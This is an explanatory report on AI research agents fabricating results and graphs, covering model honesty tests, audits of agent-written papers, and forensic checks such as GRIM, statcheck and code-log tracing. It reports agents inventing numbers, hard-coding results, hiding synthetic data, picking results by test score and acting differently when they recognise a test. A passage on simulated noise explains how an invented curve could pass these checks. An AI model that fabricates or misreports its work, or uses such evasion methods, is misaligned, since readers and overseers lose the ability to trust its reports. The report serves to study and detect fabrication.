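The checklist is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how to prevent it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote it by revising Codex's instructions 24 times in response to earlier attempts and their grades, but the final version didn't score meaningfully better than the original. It tells the agent that the graph must show the published effect at its published size, and that if the paper found a difference, identical results mean the setup is wrong. Yet it also says that "an honest miss scores far better than a manufactured match". An agent doing new research should follow only the last of these instructions, because identical results may be the correct finding.

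## Do more capable agents fabricate less?

The main reason to expect fabrication to decline as agents improve is that an agent that writes better code has fewer failed experiments, and so fewer missing results to invent. But people also give better agents harder projects, where experiments fail again, and an agent that writes well can make an invented result more convincing.

When developers have tested old and new models the same way, the newer model has usually fabricated much less. Studies of complete papers are less reassuring. Among 117 papers written by three agents, the share that contradicted their own files ranged from 5 to 77 per cent depending on the agent, and the agent that wrote the most convincing papers did not have the lowest share. None of these rates comes from the strongest models now available.

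### Old and new models on the same test

Language models from 2025 often declared success after an experiment had failed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take an idea to a finished paper with Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three broke down before the writing stage. In one case, a model claimed to have validated the hypothesis, although the experiment had produced only a dummy reward signal. Such claims were clearest when the models judged their results and outlined or revised the paper, which is also when an agent decides what a graph is supposed to show.

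Developers publish their own tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test of how honestly a model summarises a coding session that went wrong, and Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports the results. An earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview, covers prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, older models often wrote out a request to the missing tool and then invented its reply.

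| Test | Model | Rate of dishonest or invented answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a failed coding session | Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% | Digital Applied |
| | Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | |
| | Fable 5 | 4.6% | |
| Prompt that needs a missing tool | Opus 4.5 | 64.9% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| | Opus 4.6 | 74.0% | |
| | Mythos Preview | 15.2% | |

Both tests put an agent in a situation close to the one that leads to a false graph, where it has no result and should report that. The improvement is large but uneven. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and Fable 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8. The gains may not carry over to research, because neither test involves writing a paper and a developer that finds a fault can train the next model on the situation that exposed it.

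In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's system card for Astra. The count covers a broader range of behaviour than fabrication and doesn't separate out invented results.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

The best evidence from complete papers that more capable agents fabricate less comes from a small study with unusually careful grading. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public but had been submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that researchers can adjust separately. The other was how to build an alarm that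 goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. Kirgis and colleagues report that the original researchers graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6, giving the personality paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

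The faults did not include misreported figures. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The agents tended to start with ambitious claims and drop them when the results contradicted them. The personality agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its headline claim. In a survey before the runs, four of eleven colleagues had expected an agent to misreport an experiment or lie about its success.

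The main agents delegated work to subagents, however, and Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent made up or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check this work, and it caught all five before the final draft. The clean papers therefore depended on the checking as well as the model, and a system without that instruction might have published some of the five.

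The agents could also run new experiments when a reviewer criticized their work, so they didn't need to invent results. When an AI reviewer gave the personality paper 3 out of 10, the agent ran a series of stronger experiments. The writing agent that Miyai and colleagues studied received similar requests for experiments but couldn't run them, and it often invented the results.

Two papers are too few to estimate a fabrication rate, and they offer little evidence about graphs. The personality paper had no graphs in its main text, while the human researchers' paper had 15 visualisations. In a repeat of the other project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent again reported a negative finding honestly, but its draft had badly formatted figures. In the original run, the agent reported its results honestly but drew an unsound conclusion from them. It tested a few warning signals, found that they failed and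 concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

### Three agents and 117 papers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, studied many more papers and found far more mismatches. Their framework, ResearchArena, gives an ordinary coding agent only short guidelines and lets it choose an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. They used Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, from compiler design to computer vision.

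The guidelines forbade invented results and required every number in the paper to match the result files. If an experiment couldn't run, the agent was to write the reason in a separate file and move on.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that contradict their own files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
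| Papers that depart from the experimental plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Planned experiments per paper | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Hours per paper | 6.8 | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| Figures per paper | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| AI review score, manuscript only | 4.93 | 5.45 | 4.24 |
| AI review score, with code and logs | 4.51 | 4.60 | 3.38 |

Two of the researchers compared each paper with its code, result files and logs. They recorded a contradiction if a reported number didn't match the outputs, if the paper described a component that the code lacked, or if it gave a setting that differed from the configuration file. Zhang and colleagues call all of these "fabricated results", so a paper with one wrong setting counts the same as a paper with invented results. The 77 per cent for Kimi Code is therefore an upper limit on the share of its papers that contained invented numbers.

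Kimi Code had the most contradictions but drew the fewest figures, fewer than one per paper on average, so the contradiction rate does not measure how often graphs are false. With 39 papers per agent, Codex's 5 per cent is two papers, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 17 per cent. The differences between the agents are still too large to be due to chance.

Kimi Code produced the most obvious fabrications. In one of its papers, on adapting image-recognition models to new conditions, the agent typed the benchmark results into the code. A script then drew each run's result at random around those values, and the published numbers matched the typed values almost exactly. The paper also reported analyses that had no code or log. Another Kimi Code paper, on scheduling work in a computer's processor, had code that ran, but it had bugs and its results didn't match the claims in the text.

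Zhang and colleagues say that Claude Code occasionally fabricates in response to experiments that failed or gave weak evidence. One paper on compilers claimed tests on 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. This explanation for the fabrications is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues inferred it from the finished work. The execution logs in *MLR-Bench* are stronger evidence of the same pattern because they record the error that came just before the fabrication.

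Codex attempted smaller studies, so it had fewer results to invent. Empirical studies made up 87 per cent of its papers, and it often labelled them pilots or feasibility studies. One tested a single image model on a single small dataset. Forty-one per cent of Codex's papers were underpowered, which Zhang and colleagues define as having experiments too limited for the paper's question, for example because they use one small dataset or one seed where the field expects several. In the worked example, an agent that planned only two training-set sizes would have six runs to complete instead of fifteen, and fewer gaps to fill if some crashed.

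Across the three agents, the mismatch rate rises with the number of planned experiments, but three agents are too few to separate the effect of planning more experiments from other differences between the models. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them. It had the highest mismatch rate and also the highest share of underpowered papers, so running small experiments doesn't by itself prevent fabrication.

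### Better-looking papers

The review scores give some support to the worry that polish hides fabrication. The first score comes from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript. It scored Claude Code's papers half a point higher than Codex's, although Claude Code's papers contradicted their files six times as often. Claude Code's average was also slightly above the 5.42 that the system gave a typical human submission to the ICLR 2025 conference. That comparison is weak evidence of quality, because the system scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones.

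For the second score, all three coding agents reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Codex's average fell by 0.42 points and Claude Code's by 0.85, which left the two almost level. Good presentation may have hidden weak evidence from the earlier reviewers. But the reviewers and their instructions also changed, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. The near tie also depends on Codex's reviews. Codex scored its own papers a full point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers preferred Claude Code's papers by about half a point.

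Comparing fields depends less on who was reviewing. Eight of the 13 fields needed graphics processors (GPUs), and memory limits and unstable training made experiments in those fields harder to carry out. When reviewers saw only the manuscript, Codex and Kimi Code scored higher in the GPU fields than in the other five. When reviewers could also see the files, all three agents scored lower in the GPU fields than in the other five, though for Codex the difference was tiny. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in well-established fields such as computer vision, it is easier to write a good-looking paper but harder to run the experiments behind it.

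Better hardware did not improve review scores when Zhang and colleagues repeated the GPU fields with Codex on H100 processors, which are faster and have more memory than the A6000 used in the main runs. The average score with access to files fell from 4.50 to 4.26, with increases in three fields, decreases in four and no change in one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the design of the experiments is the limiting factor. The result is less informative about fabrication, because the repeat used the agent with the fewest mismatches and compared review scores, not mismatch rates. Kimi Code, which fabricated the most, might have benefited more from the extra computing power, or might not have used it.

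### Where newer models still fail

A low rate on a developer's test doesn't rule out the same fault in ordinary work. The system card that gives Fable 5's rate of 4.6 per cent also covers 886 real sessions in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of that part of the card, reports that the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

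Hard scientific tasks also cause failures. Most submissions in *Into the Unknown* failed its integrity gate, although the agents included recent models such as Fable 5. A newer model's advantage can depend on how much information it is given. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Sonnet 4.6 did better than the older Sonnet 4 only with the longer overview. If this holds more widely, switching to a newer model will help most in systems that already pass complete results to the writing agent.

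Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In 43 per cent of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. If a model reports its failures more honestly when it thinks it is being tested, a falling rate in system cards could partly reflect better recognition of tests.

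### Why the rates don't form a trend

Lining up the published figures by date, from eight tasks in ten in *MLR-Bench* down to 4.6 per cent for Fable 5, would be misleading because the tests measure different things. Opus 4.6, for example, invented answers on 74 per cent of Anthropic's missing-tool prompts, which were designed to provoke invention. In ResearchArena, 31 per cent of its papers had at least one mismatch of any kind with their files.

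The share of papers with at least one fabrication also rises with the number of claims per paper, unlike the share of claims that are fabricated. The system around the model probably matters too, since results varied widely between sources in the *FabScore* audit. Some developers' figures are hard to compare. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card doesn't even give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

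Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the current Fable and Mythos models to 9 November. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check. Skill at such tasks should reduce the number of failed runs, but it is poor evidence about what the model writes when a run does fail.

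An informative comparison would give successive models the same research tasks and budget, and audit every paper against its files by the same rules. METR has already given Mythos 5.1 a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report, and auditors could check such reports against the logs. Zhang and colleagues have released their framework, all 117 papers, the code and the logs, so other researchers could repeat the study in the same 13 fields with current models. They would need to set the experimental plan in advance, because an agent can lower its mismatch rate by attempting less.

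## Can the mismatch be found from the paper alone?

A reader can sometimes prove there is an error without opening any code, such as when a graph contradicts a table or shows an average the experiment could not have produced. But AI reviewers rarely find such contradictions in figures, and an invented graph that fits the rest of the paper may contain none.

Reviewers usually see the manuscript but not the code, result files or logs. AI reviewers given only the manuscript missed most of the fabricated claims at Agents4Science, did little better than chance at detecting the invented papers in *BadScientist*, and scored ResearchArena's papers higher than reviewers with access to the files did. Those tests covered whole papers, so they don't show how well a reviewer can check a single figure.

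### Figures that contradict the text

In *PRISMM-Bench*, Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected real contradictions by searching peer reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024 and 2025. They used a language model to pick out possible inconsistencies from 18,009 reviews of rejected or withdrawn papers, then checked these by hand, which left 384 inconsistencies in 353 papers. The most common were contradictions within a figure (23.7 per cent) and between a figure and the text (21.9 per cent). They also found that reviewers had flagged at least one inconsistency among text, figures, tables or equations in 17 per cent of the ICLR 2025 submissions.

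Selch and colleagues turned the inconsistencies into four-option multiple-choice questions and tested 21 models. The best model answered 53.9 per cent correctly. Models could sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the options. On one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 57.6 per cent right without seeing any of the paper. Putting all the options into a uniform format reduced this to 34 per cent.

The questions stated that an inconsistency existed, which a reviewer of a new paper doesn't know. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) removed that hint. They took 31 of the manuscripts, each with a documented contradiction involving a figure, and gave the page images to six models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two smaller GPT-5 models, mini and nano. They asked for a thorough, critical review and told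 the models not to assume that the paper contained an error. In one manuscript, the caption said the third of three setups took text input, but the diagram showed a photograph going into it. A reviewer could find the conflict only by comparing the caption with the diagram.

The models wrote 1,445 reviews, and two other language-model runs graded each one. Most reviews (60.6 per cent) mentioned the flawed figure, but the graders accepted only 47 (3.3 per cent) as diagnosing the contradiction. Mentioning the figure was poor evidence that a model had noticed anything wrong, because in a matched comparison, reviews mentioned the flawed figure 57.9 per cent of the time and the nearest unflawed one 53.6 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 accepted reviews, and the other five models together diagnosed the contradiction in less than 1 per cent of their reviews.

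Even 3.3 per cent is probably too high. Two of the researchers audited 100 reviews without knowing which model wrote them or how the graders had marked them. They could judge 19 of the accepted diagnoses in this sample, and both confirmed only ten. If the same share held for all 47 accepted diagnoses, the rate would fall below 2 per cent, although the sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

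In a second experiment, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues changed what the models received, with 186 reviews for each condition.

| What the model received | Reviews accepted as diagnosing the contradiction |
|---|---|
| The pages and a neutral request for a review | 4.3% |
| The same, with an instruction to check for contradictions | 7.0% |
| The same as the first, with the flawed figure named | 20.4% |
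| The figure named and the instruction to check | 17.2% |
| A shortlist of three figures that the model had chosen itself | 4.8% |
| The text without the images | 2.2% |

Naming the figure, without mentioning a flaw, raised the rate by 16 percentage points. Telling the models to check every figure and table against its caption and the rest of the paper had no clear effect, since the rise from 4.3 to 7.0 per cent could easily be chance. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be choosing which figure to check. When the models ranked figures by importance to the paper's claims, their top three included the flawed figure in only 34 per cent of runs.

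No human audited this second set of reviews, so the comparisons hold only if the graders were about equally lenient in every condition. Even with the figure named, about four in five reviews missed the contradiction. Many criticised the right part of the figure for the wrong reason.

Warnings from models that saw only the text were also unreliable. These models claimed to have found a contradiction in 36 per cent of their reviews, compared with 22.6 per cent for models that saw the pages, but they rarely identified the documented one. In the 20 manuscripts where the evidence was visible only in the image, the text-only models identified none of the contradictions in 120 reviews.

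These results are indirect evidence about AI-written papers, because Zhang, Qiu and colleagues did not choose the manuscripts for being AI-written. They also used only flaws that a human reviewer had already caught, so their results can't show how models compare with people or how many flaws both miss. Current models may do better, since newer ones have replaced the strongest of the six, and Posit's tests showed large gains in graph reading from one generation to the next.

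### Errors planted in the text

AI reviewers do much better when the error is in the text. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting passages. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, and Litvak did not check how many of those that didn't identify a planted error were correct.

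All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. One was the deletion of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Selective reporting also leaves something out, so a reviewer has to wonder about results that aren't in the paper.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into the source text of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The best systems caught 91 per cent of the numerical errors in each field. In astrophysics the best was Claude Code, which wrote and ran short programs to check the arithmetic. The systems also reviewed clean copies, and most had a false-positive rate below 10 per cent. Three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of all errors they caught.

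The numerical errors included percentages that added up to more than 100 and numbers in the abstract that no longer matched the body. A reviewer could catch these because the rest of the paper was still correct. An agent that invents a curve and then writes the abstract, caption and discussion to match it may leave no such contradiction.

### Reading values off a graph

To compare a graph with a table, a reader first needs the numbers behind the points. On an ordinary linear axis, two labelled marks are enough:

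v = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values at the two marks, p₁ and p₂ are their positions in pixels, and p is the position of the data point. Suppose the vertical axis in the worked example has 0.70 at pixel 400 and 0.90 at pixel 80, counting from the top of the image. A point at pixel 272 then has the value

0.70 + 0.20 × (272 − 400) / (80 − 400) = 0.78

A one-pixel error changes the result by the range of the axis divided by its length in pixels, here 0.20 / 320, or about 0.0006. If the axis ran from 0 to 1 over 100 pixels, a one-pixel error would change the result by 0.01, too much to separate 0.77 from 0.78 reliably. On a logarithmic axis, the formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

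Software such as WebPlotDigitizer can do this arithmetic. According to its manual, Automeris' *Digitize Charts*, the user marks known points on an axis and enters their values, and the program can then convert any position in the image to a data value.

Many graphs allow far greater precision because they are vector graphics, which store shapes as coordinates instead of pixels. *ChartDetective* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that reads these coordinates. A PDF can store them to about five decimal places and can include points hidden behind a legend. The tool's relative error was 78 per cent lower than that of pixel-based methods. Vector graphics made up 38 per cent of the 5,855 charts that Masson and colleagues counted at a human-computer interaction conference.

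If the agent in the worked example had put the true means in a table and the planned curve in the graph, the table would show 0.75 at 1,600 examples and the graph would show 0.86. The 0.11 gap is more than a hundred times the error from misplacing a point by one pixel, so the reader could be sure that one of the two was wrong, but not which one. If the agent had also put the planned values in the table, the reader would see no mismatch.

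Precise coordinates in a vector graph can also hint at how the plotting script got its values. A script that reads unrounded results would plot 58 correct answers out of 75 at 0.77333. If every point lies exactly on a whole hundredth, someone may have typed the values into the script. But the program that produced the results may have rounded them before saving, so this pattern only justifies asking for the script.

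### Averages that cannot exist

Some averages are impossible whatever the experiment found. In the worked example, each point is the average of 75 answers, each scored right or wrong. The number of correct answers must be a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/75.

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, turned this observation into a check on published averages. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. To apply it, a reader

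1. multiplies the reported mean by the number of answers;
2. takes the whole numbers on either side of the result;
3. divides each by the number of answers and rounds to the precision used in the paper;
4. compares the results with the reported mean.

If neither matches, the reported mean is impossible. The planned curve fails at three of its five points.

| Training examples | Mean in the graph | Mean × 75 | Nearest possible means | Possible? |
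|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | 54 | 54/75 = 0.72 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.78 | 58.5 | 58/75 = 0.77, 59/75 = 0.79 | No |
| 400 | 0.82 | 61.5 | 61/75 = 0.81, 62/75 = 0.83 | No |
| 800 | 0.85 | 63.75 | 64/75 = 0.85 | Yes |
| 1,600 | 0.86 | 64.5 | 64/75 = 0.85, 65/75 = 0.87 | No |

The agent also invented the value 0.85, but it passes the check because 64 correct answers out of 75 would produce it. With 75 answers, 75 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a randomly chosen wrong mean has a 75 per cent chance of passing. But Brown and Heathers calculate that six such means would all pass only 17.8 per cent of the time.

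The test is stronger when a paper reports each seed separately. One run has 25 answers, so its accuracy must be a multiple of 0.04, and three out of four random two-decimal values would fail.

A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations, which many graphs show as error bars. At 100 training examples, the three runs gave 54 correct answers in total. The smallest standard deviations possible with that total are 0, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.08. An error bar of ±0.02 therefore can't show the standard deviation of the three runs, but it could show the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of three. A reader can't apply the test unless the caption defines the error bar.

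### What an impossible average proves

An impossible mean proves that the paper contains a mistake, but the mean itself may be correct. Suppose the run for one of the three seeds crashed and the paper didn't mention it. Each point would then be based on 50 answers, so 0.78, 0.82 and 0.86 would be possible, as 39, 41 and 43 correct answers, but 0.85 would not. A reader should ask how many runs finished before accusing anyone of inventing results.

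Using the wrong denominator can lead to a false accusation. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, a preprint from July 2026, describes a dispute over psychology experiments on scent. A critic treated each participant's score as a single whole-number rating and concluded that several means were impossible. The researchers replied that each score was an average of two or three ratings, which doubled or tripled the denominator and made some of those means possible.

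Impossible means are also common in papers written by people. Brown and Heathers found at least one in 36 of the 71 psychology articles they could test. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received it for nine, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each of those nine. A failed GRIM test is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent invented anything.

The test stops working when the number of answers reaches 10ᴰ, where D is the number of decimal places in the reported mean. For a mean with two decimals, the limit is 100. A percentage with one decimal place, such as 78.3%, is a proportion with three decimals (0.783), so its limit is 1,000.

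The test is no help in much of machine learning, where test sets often contain thousands of items. Three seeds on 10,000 items give 30,000 answers, so every accuracy passes, even at four decimal places. The worked example fails only because its test set is unusually small. The test also doesn't apply to measures that can take any value, such as running time.

### Recalculating p-values

Another check compares the parts of a statistical result with each other. A program called statcheck searches a paper for test results and recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (a number that reflects the amount of data). It flags any p-value that doesn't match (LSE Impact Blog, 2018). If the recalculated value changes whether the result is significant, statcheck labels the mismatch a gross inconsistency.

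In the worked example, the agent might claim that accuracy was significantly higher with 1,600 examples than with 100. A standard test on the invented means of 0.72 and 0.86 gives z = 2.10, or a p-value of about 0.036. A printed p-value of 0.001 would conflict with this result. A printed p-value of 0.06 would be a gross inconsistency, because it is above 0.05 while the recalculated value is below.

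An agent that correctly calculates the test statistic from invented means will pass. But the statistic can sometimes reveal that the means were invented. Researchers normally calculate it from unrounded data, so recalculating it from the rounded means in the paper often gives a slightly different answer. Brown and Heathers therefore regard an exact match as suspicious when one of the means is impossible. Here, 64 correct answers at 1,600 examples would give z = 1.99, and 65 would give 2.22. No whole number of correct answers gives the reported 2.10, so either the agent calculated it from the impossible mean of 0.86 or the stated number of answers is wrong.

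The program relies on the strict style that psychology journals use for reporting statistics. Machine-learning papers rarely follow it, and many report no significance test at all, so a reader would usually have to do the calculation by hand.

### What gave Schön's graphs away

An invented graph can also look wrong even without a table or sample size to check it against. The best-documented examples come from Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs who reported that organic materials could act as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Other laboratories could not reproduce his results. Physics Today (July 2002) printed graphs from three of his papers side by side. The transistors were made of different materials, but their curves looked identical at high voltage.

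A committee appointed by Bell Labs examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16 (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*). It sorted the allegations into substituted data, unrealistic precision and results that contradicted known physics.

**Repeated noise.** Random noise should differ from one measurement to the next. MRS Bulletin's *Independent Committee Finds Scientific Misconduct in Investigation of Bell Labs Researcher* (2002) describes curves for two different molecules that had very similar noise, though their vertical scales differed by a factor of two. In a paper on polythiophene, an organic polymer, the committee found two curves that differed by a constant factor of 3.96 at every point but one.

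**Curves from formulas.** Schön admitted replacing some measurements of carbon-60 with a mathematical curve. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) quotes his explanation: "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better." Plotting the differences between neighbouring points can reveal this kind of substitution, because it makes noise easier to see. When the committee did this with the carbon-60 data, the slope followed a strikingly straight line.

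**Implausible precision.** Schön's preprint on insulating films reported how much voltage they could withstand. The results fitted a bell curve so closely that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get them. The committee also expected a different shape of curve.

The published graphs were enough to raise suspicion, but the committee needed more to establish what had happened. Schön had deleted almost all his raw data, so the investigators found the factor of 3.96 by using plotting data embedded in drafts and presentation files. They still could neither confirm nor refute the physical claims. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, told Physics Today that referees should not have been expected to catch the misconduct, because they have to assume that authors act in good faith.

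### What simulated noise would hide

An agent can avoid most of these signs without trying to. A random-number generator produces new noise for each curve, so there is usually no repetition to find. But programs often fix the generator's seed so that others can repeat the run, and a script that resets the seed to the same number before drawing each curve will give every curve the same noise. Subtracting one curve from another reveals this, because it leaves a perfectly smooth line.

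Noise also hides the formula behind a curve. Without noise, the planned curve in the worked example is suspiciously smooth. All five points lie within 0.005 of a simple formula, but with 75 answers and an accuracy near 0.8, chance should move a point by about 0.05 in either direction. A real point would land that close to its underlying curve only about 9 per cent of the time. Using the same test items for every run might reduce the scatter, but five points this close would still be surprising with 75 answers, though normal with 30,000.

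This test also fails if the agent adds noise of a believable size. The Agents4Science submission with the simulated success rate did this, and its reported spread doesn't look too precise. An agent's invented curve also wouldn't usually contradict established science, since the agent is likely to invent the result that existing research predicts. Other laboratories spent months trying to repeat Schön's claims because they were sensational, but few people would do that for a modest gain in a classifier's accuracy.

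Simulated noise can still produce impossible averages. If the agent adds random decimals to an accuracy of 0.78, a single run might come out at 0.793, which is impossible with 25 answers. But the agent can avoid this by randomly drawing the number of correct answers out of 25. Even without noise, it could replace the planned curve with 0.72, 0.77, 0.81, 0.84 and 0.87. These values rise and level off in much the same way, and each is a possible mean of 75 answers.

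The checks are weakest when an agent runs the whole experiment on mock data, because the averages are arithmetically possible, the noise is genuine and the p-values match the results. A contradiction would prove that something was wrong, but a paper without one could still contain a graph of mock data, because nothing in the manuscript records which data the program loaded.

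## Can code and logs show whether a graph is genuine?

An auditor with the code, result files and execution log can trace a plotted point to the run that produced it. This exposes curves typed in by hand, misplaced values and most mock data. Tracing can't prove that a graph is genuine, because someone may have invented the data before the logged run began or edited the log afterwards.

In a test at Carnegie Mellon University, an AI auditor that saw only the paper did about as well as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74 per cent of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. In practice, files are often missing and many experiments take too long to rerun.

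### Auditing the worked example

The graph in the worked example shows accuracy rising from 0.72 to 0.86, but the fifteen runs gave means between 0.72 and 0.77. An auditor could check the graph in seven steps.

1. **Find the plotting script.** The auditor searches the files for the code that saved the image. If there is none, an image generator may have drawn the graph, or the agent may have left the script out.
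2. **See where the script gets its values.** A sound script opens a result file, but this one contains the typed values 0.72, 0.78, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.86. That is suspicious but not conclusive, since an agent can type in real results. Reading the script also catches a wrong column, or a line that drops the points at 400 and 1,600 examples.
3. **Match each point to a result file.** The auditor recalculates each mean from its three seeds. At 1,600 examples the file gives 56 correct answers out of 75, or 0.75, and the graph shows 0.86. Four of the five points fail, so the figure is fabricated. The same comparison would catch a misattributed number, such as one seed's 0.84 in place of the mean of 0.77.
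4. **Match the file to logged runs.** The log should contain fifteen finished runs whose sizes, seeds and accuracies agree with the file. A result with no run behind it may be invented or left over from older code. If the log contains forty runs and the file only fifteen, the auditor should ask how the agent chose them, because this is how selective reporting shows up.
5. **Confirm the data and the method.** The auditor checks which dataset the program loaded and whether the accuracy function really compares the classifier's answers with the correct ones. This catches mock records, hard-coded success rates and formulas that return the expected curve. All of these can pass the earlier steps.
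6. **Rerun one point.** The point at 1,600 examples is a good choice because the claim depends on it. The auditor works in an empty folder, so that the program can't reload saved results. A rerun catches result files that the code could not have produced.
7. **Compare the results, allowing for chance.** With the same seeds and software, the rerun should give the same number of correct answers, or very nearly. With new seeds, the auditor needs to know how much the seeds vary.

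The three seeds at 800 examples gave 0.72, 0.76 and 0.84, a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the seeds vary as much at 1,600 examples, the difference between two means of three seeds has a standard error of

0.06 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.05

With so few seeds, chance could produce a gap of up to about 0.14, so a rerun with new seeds that gave 0.75 would not disprove the paper's 0.86. The stored results are much better evidence here than a rerun, unless the rerun uses the original seeds.

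The pattern of a mismatch can also reveal its cause. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a table lists errors of 0.80 and 0.60, but the code returns 0.64 and 0.36. Those are the squares of the table's values, so the code left out a square root.

### Impossible accuracies and hidden datasets

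In 2025, Nihar Shah's team at Carnegie Mellon examined two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2. Shah wanted to find out where such systems might be failing, according to Undark (2026). The team invented a task in which both systems had to work out a hidden rule for sorting sequences of coloured shapes.

In one experiment, researchers secretly mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test items. Even a classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only about 80 or 70 per cent of the labels. A clearly higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test items, a fault called data leakage.

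AI Scientist-v2 reported 100 per cent accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97.5 per cent in another. The researchers found no data leakage, but in five runs the system had generated its own data or used only part of the data it received. Its papers sometimes failed to mention this.

Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither. In one, it used synthetic data and reported 66 per cent, which was below the limit of 70, so nobody could have spotted the problem from the size of the result. The log recorded the use of synthetic data and the reason for it, which was faster training or prototyping.

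### Choosing results after the fact

The researchers also tested how the two systems choose which of several experiments to develop or report. Good practice is to choose by performance on training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, at the end. An agent that chooses by test score will tend to pick a lucky result, as happens when only the best of many runs is reported.

Shah's team gave each system sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices as before.

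| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. Both systems clearly used the test scores, and AI Scientist-v2 relied on them more. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates results in a typical paper, because the researchers created an unusually sharp conflict between the scores.

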